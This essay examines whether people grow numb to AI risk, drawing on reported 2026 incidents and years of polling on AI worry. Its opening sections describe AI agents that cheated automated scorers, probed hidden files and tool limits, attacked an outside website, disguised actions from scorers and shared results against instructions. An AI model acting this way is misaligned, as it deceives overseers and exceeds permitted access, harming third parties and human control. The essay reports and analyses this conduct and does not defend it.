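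Another mundane explanation has held up well. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argued that training had probably rewarded the agents for cheating. If a scoring program misses a cheat, the agent is rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. The findings of OpenAI's own investigation fit this explanation. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, attempts to look for hidden files and probe the limits of the available tools became more frequent, and the training then reinforced them. This explanation doesn't require malice, but it implies that stronger models trained in the same way will cheat more ambitiously, so understanding the cause is a reason for more concern unless the company changes the training.

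### Whether people were frightened

Alexander imagined a future year, "20XX", when everyone knows that AIs sometimes hack their way out of their computers, copy themselves across the internet and hide this from their programmers. In this scenario, nobody is frightened, and cybersecurity people deal with the escapes. He called it a weird vision that he couldn't quite rule out.

Part of it had come true by the end of 2026. AIs had hacked their way out of tests, and OpenAI was publishing the cases. Cotra reports that agents in the July attack also tried to disguise their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined contained disguised actions. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but the same methods would affect records that people read. They had already tried to cover their tracks when Alexander asked, in *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026),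 whether a smarter version of the AI would do so. He wrote it before those findings came out.

The first reactions to the attack were alarmed. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, a post that questions the alarm, quotes the Wall Street Journal calling the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and The Hill describing Washington as "on high alert". OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training after the incident. The pause is harder to dismiss than a phrase because OpenAI lost time in a race with its competitors.

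The day after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Lawfare, two members of Congress from opposing parties presented the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A bill that appears within a day was probably well advanced already, so it is better evidence of how worried its sponsors were beforehand than of the attack's effect.

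ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive of his country's "extreme concern" and said the company had taken far too long to report the breach. He announced an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

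The lawsuit shows that the matter had not gone away after four months, but it is weaker evidence of alarm, since lawyers can pursue a case long after the public has stopped thinking about it. Much of the Australian anger, too, was about the late and careless notice. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach a warning about technology built without guardrails, but Xinhua also quotes him as saying that its impact was "relatively minor", which seems fair given what the files contained. People can accept that the agent did little damage and still worry about what it was willing to do.

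Cotra's reaction is the most informative of these, because she learned the details and became more worried. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately and perhaps left each other notes. Her findings seemed to her more than halfway from the known cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. By takeover she meant agents gaining control first of the AI company and eventually of military power. This is her personal estimate, on a scale that nobody can check. She also expected that within six months advanced agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

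People will be able to check that forecast against events by early 2027, though a well-hidden operation would be hard to rule out. Cotra has worried about AI for years, and Alexander's 2024 essay includes an exchange between her and Yudkowsky on this subject, so her alarm isn't evidence that the public is alarmed. But it does show that someone who studies such incidents for a living can still be shocked by one, and that a full explanation doesn't always make an event seem dull.

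Her comparison partly fits the habituation argument. She compared the attack with incidents from only six months earlier and was alarmed because the step was so large. Someone who also judged against a recent baseline might not have been alarmed by the same behaviour if it had developed over a dozen smaller incidents.

The strong form of Alexander's claim is false, because something did seem frightening after a real AI had done it. His 20XX vision is harder to assess because he gave no date, and because agents that hide and survive outside their makers' computers would be a larger step than anything in the July attack. Alexander's post on the attack repeats the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Anyone who uses this distinction to play down the July attack has, in effect,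 set a new threshold for danger in advance, and should also say what they would want done if an AI crossed it.

### Signs of routine

The shock of the attack on Hugging Face may still fade. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) reports that the attack seemed unique until Anthropic checked its own data and found three similar incidents. Three days after OpenAI's admission, its president, Greg Brockman, called the attack "indicative of the times we are in" (Forlini, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The phrase could be a warning about the times or a way of making the attack sound ordinary.

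A clearer sign came in September, when a news report exposed another incident, this one involving a wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had considered this "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI had compared the new case with those it had already described and seen no need for a separate announcement. Vaughan found this kind of reasoning at NASA and called it normalization of deviance. But OpenAI then tightened its standard, saying that its disclosure practices had to expand and soon setting up a regular system for publishing such cases.

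Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes the first six reports under that system, which came out together. Four more followed in October. If a batch comes out every few weeks, readers could well start to skim. Frequent reports could also be a sign of a responsible industry. Airlines and regulators record minor faults to spot a pattern before a crash, and nobody expects each report to cause a scandal.

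It is too early to tell from the published cases whether OpenAI's new safeguards are working. Most of the 19 incidents took place before the company tightened its controls, but later ones may not have been discovered yet. OpenAI learned of three of the four June incidents in the October batch only in August or September. If incidents typically take two or three months to come to light, a list from mid-October would be missing many from August and September even if agents were misbehaving as often as before.

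Mowshowitz thought the numbness had set in before the July attack became public. He was writing about an earlier OpenAI report on a model that got around its restrictions and posted a result on a public website, although it had been told to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI took the model offline, added safeguards and then restored it. "We have become numb to all this," he wrote, noting that some readers had asked what part of the report was unexpected.

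His account and the uproar over Hugging Face came within days of each other and concerned the same company, so habituation alone is unlikely to explain the difference in reaction. The attack had an outside victim, involved hundreds of agents and led OpenAI to admit publicly that it had broken into another firm. Any of these might explain why people paid attention. If they did so because of the outside victim, future incidents that stay inside a laboratory may attract little notice, however serious they are.

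### Press coverage per incident

If reports of misbehaving AI are becoming routine, incidents of the same severity should receive less coverage over time. Nobody appears to have measured this. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) comes closest. It sorts press reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and finds that some have taken a growing share of coverage while others have declined or come and gone. But a theme's share also depends on how much coverage other themes get. Cyberattacks by AI could lose share because journalists were writing more about fake videos, even if each attack still got as many articles as before.

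Three students at George Washington University noted in an earlier study, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), that reporting on AI incidents had received little analysis. They grouped reports from the public AI Incident Database by subject and found that coverage of robots declined after 2018, self-driving cars stayed prominent, and reports about chatbots and fake images surged in 2023. The students warned that the database does not give the total number of incidents. For example, its intake fell in 2022 because of problems in collecting the data.

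Lists compiled from the news are also flawed for this purpose, because they omit incidents that no journalist covers. Suppose there are 10 incidents in one year and each gets 20 articles. Two years later there are 40 incidents, of which 10 get 20 articles each and 30 get none. Average coverage has fallen from 20 articles to 5. A researcher using press reports would find 10 incidents and an average of 20 articles in both years, and would conclude that nothing had changed.

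A better study would start from lists that don't depend on the press, such as OpenAI's disclosures or METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR's catalogue has 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and METR scored each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it tried to conceal. In 25 cases, the agent did both to some degree. Researchers could count the articles about each incident in the two weeks after its disclosure, and compare incidents with similar scores from different months. Counting from the date of the incident would not work, because the press can't report an incident the company has not yet found.

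The researchers would have to decide how to treat articles that cover several incidents. One article about four incidents might mean that editors no longer think any of them deserves its own story, or only that OpenAI published all four in the same week. The severity scores could also drift, as the verdicts on Chatbot Arena did, so the researchers should mix some old cases in with the new and have fresh raters judge them all.

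## Whether worry about AI has faded

The third premise of the habituation argument is that alarm depends on how large the latest step in AI feels, not on how far AI has come. If so, worry should jump after a shock and then fade, even while AI keeps improving. If people respond to the level of capability instead, worry should rise year after year. Or worry might rise in steps, increasing after memorable events and not fading between them.

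Pollsters can tell these patterns apart only by asking comparable groups the same question at several points in time. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that few have done this for AI.

### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It had jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly moved since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

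Pew Research Center (2026) gives its latest survey a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small movements since 2023 may be chance, but the 14-point jump between December 2022 and August 2023 is too large for that. Pew changed the wording after 2021 but used the same wording in both of those surveys. The December survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By August, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and senior AI scientists had publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. The figures can't show which of these events mattered most.

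The staircase fits this series best. Worry stayed roughly level in the three years after the jump, while METR's time horizon for the best models went from about five minutes to about twelve hours. But the series has only one rise, which is weak evidence for a staircase and could have many causes.

The plateau doesn't refute the third premise either. In the moving-baseline model, steady progress produces a steady amount of felt novelty, so alarm that depended only on novelty would also be flat. The plateau does count against the stronger claim that people have grown calm. It is also slight evidence against the model, because progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Felt novelty and worry should then both have risen, unless most people never saw the faster progress.

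Pew's question could also miss large changes in how strongly people feel. Suppose a woman rated her concern at 6 out of 10 and her excitement at 4 in 2023, and her concern has since risen to 9. She would give Pew the same answer both times. So would a man whose excitement stayed at 4 while his concern fell from 9 to 6. Alarm could therefore have grown or faded during the plateau.

The polling company YouGov asks people how concerned they are about particular harms from AI. YouGov (2025) found that between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who were "very concerned" rose from 58% to 63% for misleading AI-made video and audio, from 45% to 50% for growing dependence on technology, and from 44% to 49% for the loss of human creativity. Nine months later, YouGov (2026) found shares of 63%, 49% and 50%, in the same order. Strong worry about these harms seems to have increased and then held,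 while Pew's figure did not change. The evidence is modest, because YouGov had highlighted these harms for the rise in concern about them, and each rise is close to the polls' margins of error.

Pew also asks only about once a year. In the earlier example with one large AI release a year, people with a high threshold were alarmed for less than three months at a time, and an annual survey could miss every such period. Pew's latest survey ended on June 28, 2026, before anyone disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI's October mathematics release, so it can't show how people reacted to either.

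A new monthly index may detect such reactions in future. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports a first reading of 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, based on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults between October 1 and 26. That is on the negative side, but it is impossible to tell whether the attack lowered it without a reading from June.

### Younger and older Americans

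Pew's overall figure has stayed flat, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
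| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Adults under 30 went from 31% to 55% in five years. This runs against a simple generational reading of shifting baselines, in which the young accept AI because they have known little else. (They could also regard AI as normal and still dislike it.)

The under-30s of 2026 are partly different people from those of 2021, since 18- to 22-year-olds, who cover five of the group's twelve years of age, were still children in 2021. But many of those who were already adults must also have changed their minds. If they had stayed at 31%, about 89% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%.

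Expected job losses may be part of the reason. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest rise of any age group. These aggregate figures can't show whether the same people became both gloomier about jobs and more worried about AI.

Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found a similar pattern among young adults. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good. The figure fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% and then 47%. Pew's figure for the same age group also fell by three points in 2024. These dips could reflect slight habituation after the shock of 2023, but if so, it lasted about a year.

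Young adults' views differ by age, however. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) describes a poll that asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks to their quality of life, such as job loss. In January 2026, 60% of those aged 18 to 24 chose the risks, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. Among all adults, the share choosing the risks had risen from about 33% in the first survey to 49%. Some of that rise came from people who had previously been unsure.

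People aged 50 to 64 look most like a case of habituation. The share of them who were worried jumped to 59% in 2023 and then fell every year, to 47%. Only about a fifth of this group is replaced in three years, so turnover alone would barely produce the fall even if every newcomer had been unworried. The share who were excited rose only from 7% to 8%. Most of the change went to the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited".

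People over 65, though, were nearly as worried in 2026 as in 2023, and those aged 30 to 49 were slightly more worried. If repetition alone reduced worry, it should have done so in these groups too. Perhaps people in their fifties found more uses for AI at work, or came to feel that it would not affect them before they retired. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

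### Fear of human extinction

Pew's question is about AI in daily life, and most of the harms it brings to mind are ordinary. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", which is much closer to the subject of the habituation argument.

YouGov first asked 20,810 adults this question in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated it with 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023). The trade publication MarketingProfs relays the late 2024 result, which is the lowest so far.

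| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |

The fall from 46% to 36% is what habituation predicts, and it is the best evidence in these surveys that alarm about AI can fade. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm tracks capability, because AI improved a great deal in those twenty months. But concern then rose by six points in about three months in the spring of 2025. A defender of the habituation argument could reply that a habituated response can recover when something new happens, but to support this they would have to say what was new that spring. YouGov's report doesn't link the rise to any event.

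The polls are not perfectly comparable. Most of the later samples had about 1,100 people and a margin of error of around four points, so the rise from 36% to 45% is fairly secure, but the smaller changes along the way are not. YouGov says the question was the third of three in April 2023. In April 2026 it came last in a published list of thirty, just after a question about who should decide on the use of deadly force, which may have put people in a darker mood.

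Small changes in wording also affect the results. In early 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI ending the human race, 41% were concerned. That was lower than the figure for AI, even though AI is a technology. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% chose AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change.

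Someone can be "very concerned" about an outcome because they think it likely, or because it would be so terrible that even a small chance is too much. A person who came to think the risk was lower, but was still just as horrified by the outcome, might well give YouGov the same answer as before. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll that asked about likelihood instead, in which 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, though only 6% counted AI among their two most important issues.

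In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase…* (2023) reports a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who counted AI among the main dangers to humanity's survival. YouGov had been tracking such fears for six years. The rise came at the same time as Pew's jump, so American politics probably wasn't the only cause. But the rise alone fits both habituation and the staircase, which differ only in what they predict for later years.

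### A second rise on other questions

Several surveys found a new increase in worry after 2024 that did not appear in responses to Pew's question. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. This looks like another rise followed by another plateau.

Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share who said "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who said "more good" fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the rise may come from people forming an opinion for the first time. Semafor reports a similar change in the Bentley-Gallup poll of all adults, where the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose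 from 31% to nearly 40% after two years of improving attitudes.

These increases could have more than one explanation. AI was improving faster, its effects at work were becoming easier to see, and the news was full of warnings about jobs. The increases are harder to explain if the public is steadily getting used to AI.

Polling about jobs shows why it helps to separate what people predict from how worried they are. The share of American workers who told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% by April 2026. Yet the share who were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI hardly changed. It was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026.

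So people's forecasts changed by 17 points, while their worry about themselves changed by one. Perhaps most workers think AI will take other people's jobs rather than their own. In the April 2026 poll, 64% expected fewer jobs nationwide, but 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay to AI. Habituation could also explain why personal worry stayed flat while AI got much better, but someone who has seen no colleague replaced has a reason to stay calm even without habituation.

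Workers' concern about losing their jobs to AI may be starting to rise. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of employed people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete fell from 24% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, then rose to 30% in 2026.

### What the public expects AI to do

Americans may also be calm about the future of AI because they expect it to improve little. In April 2026, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at 22 activities, and how it would compare in ten years. For creating software, 34% thought AI was already better than professionals and 37% expected it to be better in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. For translation, the second figure was slightly lower, at 45% compared with 47%. The largest increase was for medical diagnosis, from 22% to 31%.

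Taken literally, these answers mean that ten more years of progress would make almost no difference. Some people may have answered both questions according to how much they like AI, without thinking hard about the dates. But anyone who does expect AI to stand still has no reason to fear what it will become, so their calm would come from that forecast rather than from habituation.

The results differ for other questions. In the same poll, 54% thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually. YouGov also asks Americans twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, a series that Our World in Data recommends for studying change over time. But such questions measure worry poorly, because "eventually" and "ever" set no time limit. A person can expect machines to overtake people in 200 years without being worried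 about it.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and employees of Anthropic, the AI company where the study was done. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

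A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered in August 2026, and that the two groups, though they disagreed about the future, had similar views of what AI can do now.

One would expect that pattern if the public knew today's AI reasonably well but had a weak sense of how quickly it had improved. There are other explanations. Anthropic's staff see models before the public does, they gain financially if AI succeeds, and many presumably joined because they already expected fast progress. They also get more out of AI at work: 59% said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work.

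The study shows that people can work with AI every day and still forecast major advances. It doesn't measure alarm, since an employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may welcome it.

### Specialists who answered twice

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked the same specialists the same question about AI. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of human beings at 10.

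Among the 264 specialists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who took part can't explain these increases. Individually, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The average for members of the public barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Well-known forecasters have also changed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks predictions of when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, researchers known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. These changes look more like responses to evidence than a slow drift in what the forecasters consider normal.

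Specialists can still underestimate the pace of AI progress. The institute asked how long METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of the usual 50%, would be by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already most of the way to both forecasts.

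Experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than the public did, but they were also more hopeful about it, so their higher forecasts shouldn't be read as rising alarm. When the institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The article gives only one set of answers to this question, so it doesn't show whether specialists have become more or less worried.

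### Young mathematicians in autumn 2026

AI became central to mathematicians' work within a few months. OpenAI's results came in May and August 2026, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, then asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers how they were reacting to these changes.

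They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. Of the 266 people who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said their chance of doing so had fallen over the last couple of months. Almost all of them replied before OpenAI released several hundred further results on October 6.

The group had evidently not become indifferent, even after hearing about a string of breakthroughs in five months. But the advances were large, and five months is a short time to get used to them. The group's alarm could have depended on how capable AI had become or on how large the latest advance was.

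The survey also did not measure how opinions changed. Nobody had asked these people in July, so they were comparing present feelings with remembered ones. Brandenberger and colleagues, who are early-career mathematicians themselves, call the survey an informal temperature check. They spread it through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in.

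The written comments give several reasons for a lower chance of staying, only one of which is directly about catastrophic risk. Some respondents worried about funding. One imagined an administrator choosing between AI for a professor and a postdoctoral researcher who would cost twenty times as much. Another felt that AI had devalued papers they had spent countless hours on. Another was considering a move into AI safety if they became worried enough about the risk to humanity.

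One respondent thought it had become more likely that AI would eventually force them out of mathematics, but wrote, "My plan is to ignore this and proceed with math for now." Because their behaviour had not changed, an observer who judged by behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they had got used to AI.

A follow-up in autumn 2027 would be valuable, but it could easily mislead. If the most worried mathematicians leave the field before then, the remaining group will look less worried even if nobody has changed their mind. To avoid this, Brandenberger and colleagues would have to trace the people who left. Their survey was anonymous, so they couldn't match anyone's new answers to the old ones unless respondents had given some kind of code.

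### Following the same people

The surveys show that Americans as a whole have not grown calm about AI. On most questions they were at least as worried in 2026 as in 2023, and on several they were more worried. Some individuals may still have habituated, because overall worry can hold steady if some people become less worried while others become more worried.

Suppose that 52 out of 100 people were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. They might be the same 52 people, or 20 of them might have grown used to AI while 20 others, who had never thought about it before, became alarmed. In the second case, habituation would be common, but the total would not show it. Worry could then drop quickly once few people were left to alarm for the first time.

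Comparing frequent AI users with the general public doesn't show whether familiarity with AI reduces worry. In June 2025, 27% of Americans who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that its effects on society would be negative, against 47% of all Americans. Using AI may have calmed them, or people who were already calm may have been more willing to use it. But MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% overall. Learning about AI may have alarmed these people, or they may have studied it because they were already worried.

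A panel study, in which researchers interview the same people more than once, could show what came first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has begun to collect suitable data. It surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI in February and March 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), and its next survey, in June and July, reached 1,241 (93%) of the same people (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). By linking each person's two answers, researchers can count how many became calmer and how many became more worried, even if the totals barely change.

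The second round of interviews ended on July 19, 2026, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it gives an unusually good picture of opinion just before a shock. If the center interviewed the same people soon after the admission and again a year later, it could see whose alarm rose and whether the increase lasted. It should also interview some new people, in case repeated interviews make the panel think about AI more than other people do.

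Researchers would need an experiment to separate the effect of repetition from everything else that happens in a year, which even a good panel can't do. They could send one randomly chosen group a short, true report of an AI incident every week for three months, and send another group only the last report. If the first group reacted less to that last report, repetition would be the likely cause. A report of a quite different kind of incident should then revive the first group's alarm if they had habituated, but not if they had concluded that AI incidents usually end without much harm. To tell whether that conclusion was reasonable, the researchers would need to check how accurately each group estimated the harm such incidents had caused.

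## Whether gradual progress helps or delays a response

Americans have not grown calm about AI, so if their government acts too late, public calm can't be the main reason. The last premise of the habituation argument is that societies act on alarm, and therefore act too late. This could be wrong because alarm might not lead to action, in which case reviving it would achieve little, or because societies might act in time without it.

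### Worry that does not become a priority

In Jain's poll of 3,008 voters for The Argument, an online magazine, 27% thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both.

Roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a top issue. About two thirds of those who ranked AI highly did not expect extinction, so they must have had other reasons to care about it.

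The poll's headline claim that a quarter of voters "don't care" goes too far. Each voter could name only two issues, and someone who fears extinction in 2070 may still put this month's rent first. Others may believe that no politician could prevent extinction, or may have said "likely" without much thought.

Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that AI has affected most. Two industries are weak evidence for a general rule, and voters may have wanted to protect factory jobs long before AI. Jain also compares AI to abortion, where polls did little to predict how strongly voters would react after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

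If Jain is right, societies act on harm they have felt rather than on alarm. Whether they act too late then depends on whether AI causes enough small harms before a large one.

### Waiting for others to react

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms suggests another explanation, that people notice a danger but hold back because nobody else is reacting. He drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat with a student and ignored it, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

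If the three students in a group had acted as independently as the lone students did, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually reported it in three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The smoke also built up gradually for everyone, so its slowness can't explain why lone students usually reported it and groups usually didn't.

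Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking foolish. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no such signal for advanced AI, because people could always argue about what each sign meant. But embarrassment may not fully explain the students' behavior, since a student who sees two others working calmly also has some reason to think the smoke is harmless.

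In Yudkowsky's explanation, alarm does not depend on how large the latest step feels. People could already be alarmed and still do nothing. To test this, researchers could ask people how worried they are about AI and how worried they think others are. If he is right, most people will underestimate how worried others are, and learning the actual level of worry should make them more willing to act.

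It doesn't explain The Argument's poll very well, because people can tell a pollster that AI is a top issue without looking foolish in front of their neighbours. It may fit legislators and company employees better, since their colleagues see how they react.

The experiment may also exaggerate how passive people are. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a later study of video footage of real public conflicts in several countries. Somebody usually intervened, and help was more likely when more people were present. But a fight is much easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent, and AI risk has so far been ambiguous, as the smoke was.

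### The case for small steps

OpenAI has long argued that small steps make AI safer. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and harms for themselves, and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this approach iterative deployment. The company releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one.

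Brockman suggested even smaller steps in 2023. Developers save copies of a model during training, and he pointed out that a company could release these copies one after another instead of making occasional major upgrades. He saw this as a safety opportunity, because frequent contact with the real world would expose mistaken predictions early. This kind of release schedule is also the one that most worries people concerned about habituation.

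OpenAI and Brockman accept that AI can improve in small steps, but they argue that societies can act without alarm because people can learn from experience what to do. For example, a bank that loses a little money to crude voice-cloning scams can change its security checks before convincing ones arrive.

Learning from gradual releases works only if lessons from one model apply to the next, and OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Companies must also learn those lessons in time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, while OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose what its agents had done. If other companies are no quicker than OpenAI, they will often release a new model before they have learned what went wrong with the last one.

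The public must also see what AI can do. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and it called the gap between how people use AI and what AI can do "immense". By its own account, then, most people had missed much of what three years of frequent releases were supposed to teach them. The company also recalled that when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, "daily life just kept going".

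A developer can also release AI gradually and still be cautious. OpenAI now says it held back the full version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, because it then believed powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees and says the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. A company that follows this example would start each stage only after learning from the last one, even if that slowed the release.

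### Gradual progress can still be fast

Much of the older debate about gradual progress concerns "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a sudden one. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of the most powerful AI first. Those versions would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the best AI could.

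On this view, people would get plenty of warning before the most capable systems arrived, even if no single model was a leap. But "slow" describes the order of events more than the time available. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the progress that the researcher Tom Davidson forecasts to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

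With monthly releases, a rise of 80 percentage points over 36 months would average about 2.2 points per release. If a legislature began work on a law at 20% and took 18 months, the level would be about 60% when the law passed. Each release would look modest, but the law would still be out of date.

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* cautiously concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but is not safer in every respect, which seems about right. Governments would have more time to respond to the most dangerous systems, but they would also be distracted by the large economic and social changes AI would bring before those systems existed.

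### Whether people sleepwalk into disasters

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that people who forecast disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, which he called "sleepwalk bias". He suggested that this happens partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and partly because forecasters confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says "the dam will burst" may mean "the dam will burst unless somebody repairs it", and the forecast can turn out wrong because people listened and repaired the dam.

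Schubert's examples include the Y2K bug (a flaw in how older software stored dates) and predictions that the world would run out of resources. He denies the premise that societies act too late. If he is right, a forecast that nobody will respond to AI in time deserves suspicion simply because similar forecasts have often been wrong.

Schubert's examples don't establish how often warnings of disaster have been wrong. Readers of the essay replied with disasters that people had seen coming and not prevented, including the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. The fisheries are an awkward case for Schubert because Pauly first identified shifting baselines there. Any such list also leaves out disasters that nobody survived. A fairer test would be to collect warnings from old newspapers or government reports, chosen without knowing how things turned out, and count how many of the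 predicted disasters happened despite a serious effort to prevent them.

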